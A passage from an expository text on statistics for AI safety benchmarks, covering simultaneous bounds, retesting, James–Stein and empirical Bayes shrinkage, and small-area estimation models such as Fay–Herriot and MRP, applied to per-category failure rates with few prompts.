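Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, criticise Bonferroni and locally simultaneous inference for centring the interval on a biased estimate, so the interval must be wide enough to make up for the bias. In their simulations, which added noise to the selection, even the narrowest possible interval of this kind was wider than one that accounted for the selection directly.

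### Normal approximations with few failures

The conditional and hybrid intervals assume normally distributed estimates with known or estimable variances. Small failure counts aren't normally distributed, and the normal approximation is far off in the tail, which is the part that matters when correcting for 40 categories.

Suppose again that 40 categories have 50 prompts each and a true failure rate of 4%. Analysts know the standard error exactly and use the normal distribution to compute simultaneous 95% lower bounds. Each bound is 3.02 standard errors, or 8.4 points, below the observed rate, so it is wrong whenever the category has seven or more failures. Under the normal approximation, at least one bound should be wrong in at most 5% of tests, but the exact figure is 13.5%. Conditional intervals depend even more on the tail of the distribution, since they may compare probabilities 30 standard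 errors from the mean, where a normal approximation to a count of failures is meaningless.

Results are better when counts are larger. In simulations of a different selection problem, *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) found that conditional and hybrid intervals had correct coverage with samples of only 100, but ten prompts with one or two failures are a much harder case.

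Sood avoids the normal assumption by restating the conditional method in terms of p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis is true, here that a category's failure rate is at most 4%. The conditional test rejects this hypothesis for the category with the smallest p-value if that value is at most $\alpha$ times the second smallest. In the running example, the p-value is 0.014 for A and 0.058 for B. Their ratio is 0.25, well above $\alpha = 0.05$, so the test can't show that A's failure rate is above 4%. If any of the other 36 categories had a p-value between these two, the ratio would be even higher.

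This calculation treats the p-values as continuous, but a category with ten prompts can produce only 11 different values. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, point to a method that makes discrete p-values continuous by adding a random draw. The guarantee then holds, but two analysts with the same results may reach different conclusions because their random draws differ.

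The zoom correction can do without the normal distribution if the analyst supplies some other valid limit on the errors. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for pass/fail results:

$$\Pr(p_i - \hat p_i > r) \le e^{-2 n_i r^2}.$$

With ten prompts and a permitted error of 0.00125, this gives a margin of 58 points, so C's upper bound would be 58% instead of the 49% given by the exact bound. The old exact bound with Bonferroni's correction is therefore hard to improve on for small categories.

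### Many overlapping groups

Evaluators may also sort the same prompts in several ways, for example by topic, language and style of attack, and look at every combination. The groups then overlap and their number grows quickly. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but ignores the overlap, even though conclusions about two groups that share most of their prompts will nearly always be right or wrong together.

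Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for this. They resample the whole dataset many times and, each time, record the largest gap between any group's resampled rate and its observed rate. Using the 95th percentile of these gaps as the margin for every group would work poorly when some groups are tiny. Rates in tiny groups vary so much that the bootstrap can't estimate this percentile reliably, and the margin would be far too wide for large groups.

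Their first solution weights each movement by the square of the group's share of the data, which keeps small groups from dominating. But undoing the weighting at the end means dividing the margin by that square, so a group with a tenth of the data would have a margin 100 times as wide as the whole dataset's. In their example, the bounds were useless for all but the largest groups.

They therefore rescale the movements before taking the maximum. Let $\hat P$ be the group's share of the data, $s$ the standard deviation of the results in the whole dataset, $p_*$ a threshold chosen by the analyst and $t^*$ the 95th percentile from the bootstrap. In the version they recommend for most uses, the margin is

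$$t^* \cdot \frac{\max(\hat P,\, p_*)^{3/2}\, s}{\hat P^{2}}.$$

For groups above the threshold, the powers of $\hat P$ combine to $1/\sqrt{\hat P}$, so the margin depends on group size in the same way as an ordinary standard error. Below the threshold, the margin is proportional to $1/\hat P^2$, so a group half as large has a margin four times as wide. The paper's example sets $p_*$ at 1%. In an evaluation with 2,000 prompts, C's ten prompts would be 0.5% of the data, and its margin would be 2.8 times as wide as under the square-root rule. The rescaling also slightly widens the margins of the largest groups.

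Cherian and Candès tried this on simulated data with prediction intervals that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input variable and could state with 95% confidence that no range of length 1 had coverage below 80.2% and no range of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%.

They use a weaker standard for flagging bad groups. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that don't deserve the flag. They tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, using data on 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They flagged groups with false positive rates more than five percentage points above average and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. They argue that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying fairness. The same reasoning applies to a safety evaluation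 in which a flag leads only to more testing.

These guarantees hold only for large samples. C's ten results include no failures, so no resample of them does either, and the bootstrap estimate of the uncertainty in C's rate is zero. C's margin therefore depends on the other categories, because it comes entirely from the spread of results in the whole dataset and from variation in other groups. For 40 separate categories, some with ten prompts, exact bounds are safer. The bootstrap is more useful for hundreds of overlapping groups with many prompts in each.

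### Testing the flagged category again

The simplest way to deal with selection is to test the flagged category again on newly written prompts. Perry and colleagues explain that when the data used for selection and estimation are independent, the analyst can treat the selected target as if it had been fixed in advance. The exact bound then applies without correction for the other 39 categories, no matter how the evaluators chose this one.

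Suppose the evaluators flag A and write 100 new prompts for it. Eight or more failures would show at the 5% level that A's rate is above 4%. If A's true rate is 12%, as the original test suggested, the chance of this result is 92%. With 50 new prompts, they would need at least five failures and would have a 73% chance of getting them. But A was probably flagged partly by chance, so its true rate may well be lower. If it is 8%, a retest with 100 prompts has only a 55% chance of producing at least eight failures.

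Retesting one flagged category takes fewer prompts than enlarging the whole evaluation. Adding 100 prompts to every category would take 4,000, and 3,900 of those would go to categories that nobody had flagged. Evaluators can also retest a category that looked good. To show that C's failure rate is below 5%, they need 59 fresh prompts without a failure. If they had picked C from a table of 40 categories and relied on that table alone, they would have needed 131 prompts without a failure.

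Most of the work in retesting is writing new prompts. They have to represent the category as the old ones did, which is difficult if the originals came from other authors or from a source that has run out. The evaluators must also leave the original results out of the new estimate, since including them would bring back the selection bias. If they retest five categories and want all five bounds to hold simultaneously, they need a Bonferroni correction for five. If developers repeat the retest until they get a good result, that result is also biased by selection.

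Retesting one category gives no evidence about whether another is worse, so evaluators should retest several when the category ranked worst is often not the one with the highest true failure rate.

### The objection that the bounds are too wide

An upper bound of 49% for a category with no observed failures does little to help anyone decide whether to release a model. It doesn't distinguish a harmless category from a dangerous one, and most of the smallest categories in a benchmark will have bounds like this.

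One response is to report nothing for such categories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cutoff is loosely based on simulations in which limiting false positives without losing the power to detect real effects was hardest at that size. It applies to the whole sample, not to subgroups. If evaluators applied it to each category, it would remove B, C and all of SORRY-Bench's categories, as the NCHS's 30-case minimum would, but it would keep HarmBench's two smallest.

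A minimum category size keeps readers from trusting a noisy rate, but it can hide a serious problem. Suppose the model fails on eight of ten prompts in some category. The exact lower bound on its failure rate is 49%, or 29% after correction for 40 categories. Ten prompts are enough to show that this category has a high failure rate, but a 15-item minimum would leave its result out. Exact bounds are valid at any size, so evaluators can publish the count and the bound for small categories and omit only the percentage.

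The width of C's bound isn't a defect of the method either, because ten prompts alone can't support a lower one at 95% confidence. If evaluators reported an upper bound of 20% whenever a category had no failures in ten prompts, a category with a true rate of 21% would pass all ten about 9% of the time. The bound would be wrong each time, nearly twice as often as a 95% guarantee allows. The same argument rules out every figure below 26%, including the 24% that follows from a uniform prior. To lower C's upper bound, the evaluators need either more prompts in C or an assumption that connects C to the other categories, such as a shared prior.

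## The case for shrinking noisy rates toward a common mean

If most categories in a benchmark have failure rates of a few per cent, category C is unlikely to have a rate of 26%, even though passing all ten of its prompts doesn't rule that out. Shrinkage methods turn this reasoning into a calculation. Each category's estimate then depends partly on the others' results, which advocates of these methods accept because the estimates as a group are closer to the truth, often much closer.

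### The James–Stein result

The first proof that separate estimates can be improved as a group came from Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. He considered $K$ independent measurements $X_1, \dots, X_K$, each normally distributed around its own unknown mean $\theta_i$ with variance 1. The usual estimate of each mean is the measurement itself. The loss is the sum of the squared errors,

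$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2,$$

and for the usual estimates it averages $K$, whatever the true means are. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula with a lower expected loss:

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{K-2}{\sum_j X_j^2}\right) X_i.$$

Its expected loss is

$$K - (K-2)^2 \operatorname{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_j X_j^2}\right],$$

which is below $K$ for every possible set of true means, provided that there are at least three of them. With one or two means, no estimator beats the usual one everywhere. The gain is greatest when all the true means are zero. The expected loss is then 2, compared with 40 for the usual estimates of 40 means. As the true means move away from zero, it rises gradually toward $K$.

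The formula can shrink the measurements toward any value chosen in advance, not only zero. It can also shrink them toward their average, with $K-3$ in place of $K-2$ and squared distances from the average in the denominator. This version needs at least four means.

The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but not a lower error for each mean. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, gives a simulation with ten means, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinking toward zero cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the nine ordinary means, but it raised the error for the outlier from 1.08 to 2.04. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reports that, with $K$ means, the expected squared error for a single mean can be as much as $K/4$ times that of the usual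 estimate, or ten times for 40 means.

The guarantee also does not fully hold for pass/fail tests. If a model always fails in some categories and never fails in others, the direct estimates have no error, so any shrinkage toward the average adds error. The case for shrinking failure rates therefore depends on the true rates being reasonably close together.

### Why shrinking lowers the total error

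Suppose we multiply every measurement by the same number $c$. The expected total error is the variance plus the squared bias:

$$c^2 K + (1-c)^2 \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

If we reduce $c$ slightly below 1, the variance falls in proportion to the reduction, while the squared bias grows only with its square. Some shrinkage is therefore always better than none. The best value is

$$c = 1 - \frac{K}{K + \sum_i \theta_i^2}.$$

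We don't know the true means, but the sum of the squared measurements averages $K + \sum_i \theta_i^2$, so we can use it to estimate the denominator. This gives the James–Stein formula, except that James–Stein has $K-2$ in the numerator instead of $K$. The smaller numerator corrects for the reciprocal of a noisy quantity being too large on average.

Stigler (1990) explains the result as a regression problem, an approach that goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Noise makes the observed values more spread out than the true values. On a plot with observed values on the horizontal axis and true values on the vertical axis, the line that best predicts the true values therefore has a slope below 1. If noise accounts for half the variance of the observed values, the slope is one half, and each estimate should be half as far from the average as the observed value.

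The result holds even when the quantities are unrelated, which is why many statisticians found it paradoxical. But the gain is usually negligible in that case, because the true values tend to be far apart compared with the noise, so the formula barely shrinks the estimates.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris wanted to show that the gains from shrinkage were large enough to matter. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that they wouldn't exceed 10% in practice. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 Major League players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. A batting average is the share of attempts that produce a hit, so it is a rate like a failure rate.

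They transformed the averages so that each had a variance close to 1, then applied the James–Stein formula. It gave a weight of 21% to each player's own record and 79% to the average of all 18. These are some of the results, converted back to batting averages:

| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
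| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error fell by a factor of 3.5, from 17.56 to 5.01. The shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris included him on purpose, as an unusually good hitter who would be a hard case for the method. His observed average was too high, and the method's estimate was too low by about the same amount. They also tried a version that limits how far any estimate can move from the observed value. With one such limit, Clemente's estimate was .334 and the total error fell by a factor of 3.9.

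The study is a good demonstration, but its data are much richer than those in many safety evaluations. The players averaged about 12 hits each, whereas a ten-prompt category with a failure rate of 4% usually has no failures. The players also all had the same number of attempts, so shrinkage couldn't change their order.

### Learning the prior from the data

James and Stein made no assumption about where the true means came from. If the means are drawn from a normal distribution, the James-Stein formula is close to what Bayes' rule would give, with an estimate in place of the unknown variance. Herbert Robbins had separately developed a more general form of this idea in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, which considers the same estimation problem occurring repeatedly, with the true values drawn from one unknown distribution. With enough repetitions, we can learn what we need to know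 about that distribution and use it as the prior.

His best-known formula applies to counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when there are many prompts and failures are rare. Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of failures in a category, and let $P(x)$ be the share of all categories with $x$ failures. Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{E}[\lambda \mid x] = \frac{\int \lambda\, e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}/x!\; dG(\lambda)}{P(x)} = (x+1)\,\frac{P(x+1)}{P(x)},$$

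where $G$ is the unknown prior. The second step works because the extra $\lambda$ turns the formula for $x$ failures into the formula for $x+1$. The prior has disappeared from the right side, and we can estimate what remains by counting categories. If 12 categories had no failures and nine had one, those with none would average about $1 \times 9/12 = 0.75$ failures in a repeat of the test.

For binomial counts with the same number of prompts in every category, the corresponding formula needs the results of one more prompt. Robbins therefore set one prompt aside. With enough categories, this method does about as well as knowing the prior and using all the prompts but one.

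Forty categories are too few for this kind of counting. If one category had six failures and none had seven, the Poisson formula would estimate an expected count of zero for the category with six. Evaluators need to assume a shape for the prior that a few numbers can describe, and estimate those numbers from all the categories.

### A beta prior for failure counts

The convenient shape for failure rates is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

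$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}.$$

The average is $\mu = a/(a+b)$, and for a given average, a larger $a+b$ means that the rates lie closer together. When a category has $x$ failures in $n$ prompts, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the binomial probability of the result, which is proportional to $p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$. The exponents add:

$$p^{a+x-1}(1-p)^{b+n-x-1}.$$

This is another beta distribution, with parameters $a+x$ and $b+n-x$. Its average is the shrunken estimate:

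$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n} = \frac{n}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The right side is a weighted average of the category's observed rate and the prior average. The prior has the same weight as $a+b$ prompts, so the two count equally when the category has exactly $a+b$ prompts.

The weight on the category's own data also follows from the variance decomposition for direct estimates. The between-category variance of a beta distribution is $\tau^2 = \mu(1-\mu)/(a+b+1)$, and substituting this gives

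$$\frac{n}{n+a+b} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \operatorname{E}[p(1-p)]/n}.$$

The weight on a category's own data is therefore the share of the variance that comes from real differences between categories, as in the regression explanation.

The running example uses a Beta(1, 24) prior. Its mean is 4%, its standard deviation is 3.8 percentage points, and it carries as much weight as 25 prompts.

| Category | Observed rate | Weight on own data | Shrunken estimate | 95% upper bound, own data | 95% upper bound, shared prior |
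|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6 of 50) | 12% | 67% | 9.3% | 22% | 15% |
| B (2 of 10) | 20% | 29% | 8.6% | 51% | 17% |
| C (0 of 10) | 0% | 29% | 2.9% | 26% | 8% |
| D (20 of 400) | 5% | 94% | 4.9% | 7% | 7% |

Shrinkage reverses the order of A and B. B's observed rate is higher, but B has so few prompts that shrinkage removes most of its distance from the average. Under the model, the probability that A has the higher true rate is only 58%.

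Efron and Morris found a larger reversal in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the level expected for the ages of its residents, but with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced the estimate to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The next city was 21% above its expected level with a standard error of 4 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate only to 19%.

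C's upper bound falls from 26% to 8.4%. Its posterior is Beta(1, 34), and the bound is the rate $U$ that solves

$$(1-U)^{34} = 0.05.$$

This is the equation for an exact bound after 34 prompts without a failure. Ten of these prompts came from C, and the prior adds the equivalent of 24 more. The whole improvement therefore comes from the assumption that links C to the other categories. With no data from C, the prior alone would put the bound at 11.7%.

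The 8.4% bound also has a weaker guarantee than the exact one. If the true rates follow the prior, it holds for 95% of the categories that pass all ten prompts, but it doesn't hold 95% of the time for each category. Under Beta(1, 24), about 8% of categories have true failure rates above 10%. Whenever one of them passes all ten prompts, the 8.4% bound is below its true rate.

### Estimating the prior

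Evaluators can estimate $a$ and $b$ by matching the average and variance of the observed rates, which statisticians call the method of moments. Suppose all 40 categories have 50 prompts, and their observed rates have an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Let $S^2$ be the observed variance and $\hat\mu$ the observed average. Subtracting the noise, as in the correction for disparity measures, gives

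$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{S^2 - \hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/n}{1 - 1/n} = \frac{0.00221 - 0.00077}{0.98} = 0.00147.$$

The formula for the variance of a beta distribution then gives $a+b = 0.0384/0.00147 - 1$, or about 25. Since the average is 4%, $a$ is about 1 and $b$ about 24.

When categories differ in size, evaluators should give less weight to the noisier rates. Datta and Ghosh describe one way to do this for normally distributed estimates: divide each category's squared distance from the common mean by the variance expected for that category, including $\tau^2$, and use the $\tau^2$ that makes these ratios add up to $K-1$.

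Another method is to choose the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging the binomial probability over the prior gives the chance of $x_i$ failures in a category whose true rate is unknown:

$$\Pr(x_i \mid a, b) = \binom{n_i}{x_i}\frac{B(a+x_i,\; b+n_i-x_i)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The product of these probabilities over all the categories is the *marginal likelihood*, and a computer can search for its maximum. This method handles unequal sizes automatically and uses the whole distribution of the counts instead of just their average and spread.

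Both methods then treat the estimated prior as if it were known. A fully Bayesian analysis instead gives $a$ and $b$ a prior of their own and averages the results over all plausible values. This adds a term to the variance of each estimate. In the notation of Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, with normal estimates $y_i$, sampling variances $V_i$ and a known common mean $\mu$, the posterior variance is

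$$V_i(1-\hat B_i) + v_i\,(y_i-\mu)^2.$$

Here $\hat B_i$ is the expected amount of shrinkage, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and $v_i$ is the uncertainty about that amount. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so ignoring it does the most harm for extreme categories. Under an approximation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, if a category is four standard errors above the mean and its estimate shrinks halfway, this term widens its interval by about 20% in a table of 40 categories and about 80% in a table of ten.

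Not knowing the variance matters less for the estimates. Datta and Ghosh show that, when sampling variances are equal, not knowing it adds at most twice the sampling variance of one category to the expected total error, however many categories there are. Shrinkage can also improve intervals. Morris, in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, obtained intervals 37% shorter than the usual ones in an application, and they still contained the true values more often than their nominal rate.

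### When the estimated variance is zero

When failures are rare, the data contain little information about how much the true rates differ. If every category had a true rate of 4%, about 27 of 40 ten-prompt categories would have no failures. If the true rates followed Beta(1, 24), about 28 would. The observed rates can easily vary less than noise alone would predict, and the moment estimate of the between-category variance is then zero. Maximum likelihood can also give zero.

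An estimated variance of zero between categories means complete pooling, so every category gets the same estimate, even D, which has 400 prompts and needs little pooling. The usual formula also gives each estimate an error bar of zero width, at least if the analyst treats the common mean as known. A rough calculation suggests that, for 40 categories of ten prompts each with true rates drawn from Beta(1, 24), the moment estimate of the variance would be zero about one time in five, although the true standard deviation is 3.8 points.

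Morris and Tang consider normal estimates for $K$ categories with equal sampling variance $V$ and a known mean. They show that the maximum likelihood estimate of the between-category variance is zero more than half the time when the true variance is at most $2V/(3K)$. Even when the estimate is positive, maximum likelihood tends to shrink the category estimates too much and understate their uncertainty. They warn that nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value only 50% to 80% of the time.

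One way to avoid estimating the between-category variance as zero is to multiply the likelihood by that variance before maximizing it. The product is zero when the variance is zero, so the maximum can't be there. Suppose ten measurements each have a sampling variance of 1, and their squared distances from a known mean add up to 8. Noise alone would make the sum 10 on average, so maximum likelihood estimates the between-category variance as zero and shrinks every estimate to the mean. The adjusted likelihood has its maximum at 0.64, so each estimate keeps 39% of its distance from the mean.

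The procedure deliberately favours larger differences between categories than the data show, to avoid overconfidence. In the cases Morris and Tang checked, the intervals reached or exceeded their nominal coverage. *Rgbp* (2016), a package for the statistical language R, extends the procedure to binomial counts.

A fully Bayesian analysis avoids the problem by averaging over possible variances instead of choosing one, but it needs a suitable prior for the variance. Datta and Ghosh show that, in the equal-variance normal model with a common mean, a flat prior gives a valid posterior distribution if there are at least four categories. A prior proportional to $1/\tau^2$ never does, because it puts infinite weight on variances near zero.

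A weakly informative prior rules out absurd values and lets the data determine the rest, but what counts as weak depends on the problem. A tutorial from Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, analyses the baseball data using a prior on $a+b$ with density proportional to $(a+b)^{-2.5}$ above 1. This prior puts only 0.8% probability on values above 25, so in an evaluation with few failures it would favour much weaker pooling than Beta(1, 24), for which $a+b = 25$.

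### How far the prior moves the answers

The table below repeats the running example with five priors. The second column gives the prior's average, and the third gives the number of prompts the prior counts for.

| Prior | Average | Prompts | A | B | C | C's 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 13.5% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 24% |
| Beta(0.4, 9.6) | 4% | 10 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
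| Beta(1, 24) | 4% | 25 | 9.3% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| Beta(4, 96) | 4% | 100 | 6.7% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Beta(2, 23) | 8% | 25 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 13% |

D's estimate stays between 4.8% and 5.2% under all five priors. B's ranges from 5.5% to 25%, and even among the three priors with an average of 4%, its highest estimate is more than twice its lowest. With that average, A ranks above B only if the prior's weight, $a+b$, is more than about 17 prompts. An analyst who estimates $a+b$ as 10 instead of 25 would therefore name a different worst category.

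C's upper bound changes surprisingly little with the strength of the prior. A weaker prior allows for more categories with high failure rates, but also for more with rates near zero, and ten passes in a row make a rate near zero more likely. The prior's average matters more. Doubling it from 4% to 8% raises the bound from 8.4% to 13%.

The average is easier to estimate than the strength of the shrinkage. With 40 categories of 50 prompts and observed rates that have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the standard error of the average is only about 0.7 points, so an average of 8% would be implausible. C's bound is therefore less fragile than the order of A and B, provided that C resembles the other categories. If evaluators have prior reason to expect more failures in C, they should shrink its rate toward a prediction that reflects this instead of toward the average.

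## The case for using what is known about each category

Shrinking every rate toward one common mean assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before the test marks one as more likely to fail than another. Evaluators usually do have such information. They may know how often the previous version of the model failed in each category, which languages the prompts are in, or how many of them disguise a request as fiction. Survey statisticians call this auxiliary information and use it to predict each category's rate, then shrink the observed rate toward that prediction.

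Statisticians used cheap data to make predictions before the theory of shrinkage existed. Ghosh (2019), in *Small Area Estimation*, describes a study published in 1953 that estimated how many radio stations people heard during the day in more than 500 US counties. Only about 20% of families replied to the mail surveys, so the figures were biased. Interviewers collected better figures in 85 county areas, and these had a correlation of 0.70 with the mail figures. The statisticians then fitted a line to the two sets of figures and estimated the value for each county without interviews as 0.52 plus 0.74 times its mail figure. Evaluators could do the same by using a cheap automatic grader in every category and careful human grading in some.

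The radio formula gave predictions for counties that had no interviews. When a category has some results of its own, evaluators need a rule for combining them with the prediction.

### The Fay–Herriot model

The standard rule comes from a 1979 paper by Robert Fay and Roger Herriot on incomes in small places. Their model has one equation for the true rates and one for the observed rates:

$$p_i = z_i^\top\beta + u_i, \qquad \hat p_i = p_i + e_i.$$

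Here $z_i$ lists the known facts about category $i$, and $\beta$ holds the regression coefficients, which are the same for all categories. The true rate differs from the prediction $z_i^\top\beta$ by $u_i$, which has variance $\tau^2$. The observed rate differs from the true rate by the sampling noise $e_i$, which has variance $V_i$. In this model $\tau^2$ measures only the variation in true rates that the prediction doesn't explain, rather than all the variation in true rates across categories, as it did with a common mean.

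Suppose we give the observed rate a weight $w$ and the prediction a weight $1-w$. The error of the combined estimate is $w e_i - (1-w)u_i$, and its expected square is

$$w^2 V_i + (1-w)^2\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $wV_i = (1-w)\tau^2$, so the best weight on the category's own data is

$$w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_i}.$$

This weight has the same form as the one under a common mean, but a good predictor makes $\tau^2$ smaller, so the prediction counts for more in each estimate. The expected squared error at the best weight is $w_iV_i$.

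In the running example, the true rates have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Suppose the previous version's failure rates explain three-quarters of the variance, leaving an unexplained standard deviation of 1.9 points. If we treat the coefficients and $\tau^2$ as known, the typical (root mean squared) errors are as follows.

| Estimate | Weight on own data, 10 prompts | Typical error, 10 prompts | Weight on own data, 400 prompts | Typical error, 400 prompts |
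|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 6.1 points | 100% | 1.0 points |
| Shrunk toward the common mean | 29% | 3.2 points | 94% | 0.9 points |
| Shrunk toward the prediction | 9% | 1.8 points | 80% | 0.9 points |

The predictor nearly halves the error for a ten-prompt category and makes almost no difference to one the size of D.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate $\beta$ and $\tau^2$. Fay and Herriot alternated between fitting the regression for a given $\tau^2$, with each area weighted by $1/(\tau^2+V_i)$, and re-estimating $\tau^2$. To re-estimate $\tau^2$, they used the method of moments for categories of unequal size, but measured distances from the prediction instead of the common mean and subtracted the number of coefficients, instead of 1, from $K$.

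The model treats each $V_i$ as known, which causes a problem for failure rates. The usual formula gives category C a variance of zero, so the model puts 100% of the weight on that category's own ten prompts. One remedy is to calculate $V_i$ from the predicted rate instead of the observed one.

### Incomes in small places

The method came into use after Congress directed the Census Bureau to estimate income per person for every local government, for a programme of federal payments called Revenue Sharing (Fay, 2024, *The Area-Level Model*). The 1970 census had collected incomes from a 20% sample, so a village of 200 people would have contributed about 40. The Bureau considered such samples too small for places with fewer than 500 people and used the county average instead.

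Fay and Herriot replaced the county figure with a weighted average of each village's own sample estimate and a regression prediction. For most villages, the regression used the county average, the value of housing, and income per exemption on tax returns. The sampling variances came from a formula they had fitted to data from eight states. Computing time was so scarce that they tested the method on about five states and could run it for the whole country only once.

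Before adopting the new figures, the Bureau reviewed them state by state and compared them with a limited number of special censuses, which supported the change. The Bureau also replaced the direct estimates for places with 500 to 999 people. Fay points out that it was already publishing figures for these places, so it only had to decide whether the new ones were better. Deciding whether to publish figures that reliability standards had previously suppressed would have been different. Evaluators who now leave out ten-prompt categories face this second kind of decision, and they couldn't settle it by showing that model-based estimates are better than a poor alternative.

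In a later test, Ghosh and colleagues estimated the median income of four-person families in the 50 states and the District of Columbia and compared their estimates with the census figures for 1979. The direct survey estimates were wrong by $1,090 on average, the Census Bureau's regression estimates by $723 and the shrunken estimates by $451. The shrunken estimates used an additional predictor, the median from the previous census, which may explain some of their improvement over the Bureau's.

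### Using facts about individual prompts

The Fay–Herriot model needs only one line of data per category. If evaluators also know something about each prompt, such as its length or language, they can use a unit-level model. Battese, Harter and Fuller introduced the standard version in 1988 to estimate the area under corn and soybeans in US counties. Surveyors had measured the crops in a few segments of land per county, and satellite images covered all of it. For segment $j$ in county $i$, the model is

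$$y_{ij} = z_{ij}^\top\beta + u_i + e_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the measured crop area and $z_{ij}$ contains the numbers of satellite pixels classified as corn and as soybeans. The county effect $u_i$ has variance $\sigma_u^2$ and is the same for all segments in the county, while $e_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and differs between segments. The estimate for the whole county is

$$\bar Z_i^\top\beta + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/n_i}\left(\bar y_i - \bar z_i^\top\beta\right),$$

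where $\bar Z_i$ is the average of the satellite data over the county and $\bar z_i$ is the average over the measured segments only. The bracket compares the measured segments with what the satellite data predict for those same segments. If surveyors happened to visit the parts with the most corn, the model corrects for that. In the same way, evaluators can correct for a category whose ten test prompts happen to be unusually long, provided they know how long such prompts are in general.

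For pass/fail results, a straight line could predict rates below zero. The usual solution is to model the log-odds of failure:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = z_{ij}^\top\beta + u_i.$$

The left side, called the logit, can take any value, and converting it back always gives a rate between 0 and 1. An increase of 0.69 on this scale doubles the odds of failure. The weight no longer has a simple formula, so analysts usually fit the model by simulation. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a Bayesian version. The computer draws many plausible sets of coefficients and area effects, uses each set to simulate an outcome for everyone in the population, and calculates each area's rate every time. The average of an area's simulated rates is its estimate, and their spread gives the credible interval.

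### How large the error is

The expected squared error $w_iV_i$ is too optimistic because it assumes that $\beta$ and $\tau^2$ are known. In 1990, Prasad and Rao worked out an approximation for the Fay–Herriot model that adds a term for each. With equal sampling variances and a common mean as the only predictor, it becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2V}{\tau^2+V} + \frac{V^2}{K(\tau^2+V)} + \frac{2V^2}{K(\tau^2+V)}.$$

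The second term comes from estimating the mean and the third from estimating $\tau^2$. In the running example, with 40 categories of ten prompts each, the three terms are 10.5, 0.7 and 1.3 squared percentage points. The last two raise the typical error from 3.2 to 3.5 points, and they would be four times as large with ten categories. Each predictor adds a coefficient to estimate, so 40 categories are enough for only a few predictors.

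Analysts also have to use an estimate of $\tau^2$ in this formula, which makes the first term too small on average, by about the size of the third term. Prasad and Rao therefore count the third term twice. The approximation improves as the number of areas grows, but it depends on the model being right.

### Predicting every combination

Evaluators may want to break results down by topic, language and format at once. With 40 topics, five languages and four formats, there are 800 combinations, or cells, and an evaluation with 2,000 prompts would average 2.5 prompts per cell. Political scientists have the same problem when they estimate opinion in every US state from one national poll. Their main method is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which Gelman and Little introduced in 1997. It uses the fact that respondents of the same age, sex and education have much in common even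 when they live in different states.

The first step is to fit a multilevel model to all the data. For topic $t$, language $l$ and format $f$, it could be

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{tlf}) = \alpha + a_t + b_l + c_f + d_{tlf}.$$

The model treats each set of effects as draws from a distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data, so poorly measured effects shrink toward zero. A cell may have only two or three prompts, but if prompts are spread evenly across cells, the model estimates each topic effect from 50 prompts, each language effect from 400 and each format effect from 500. The last term, $d_{tlf}$, allows for a combination that is worse than its topic, language and format effects predict.

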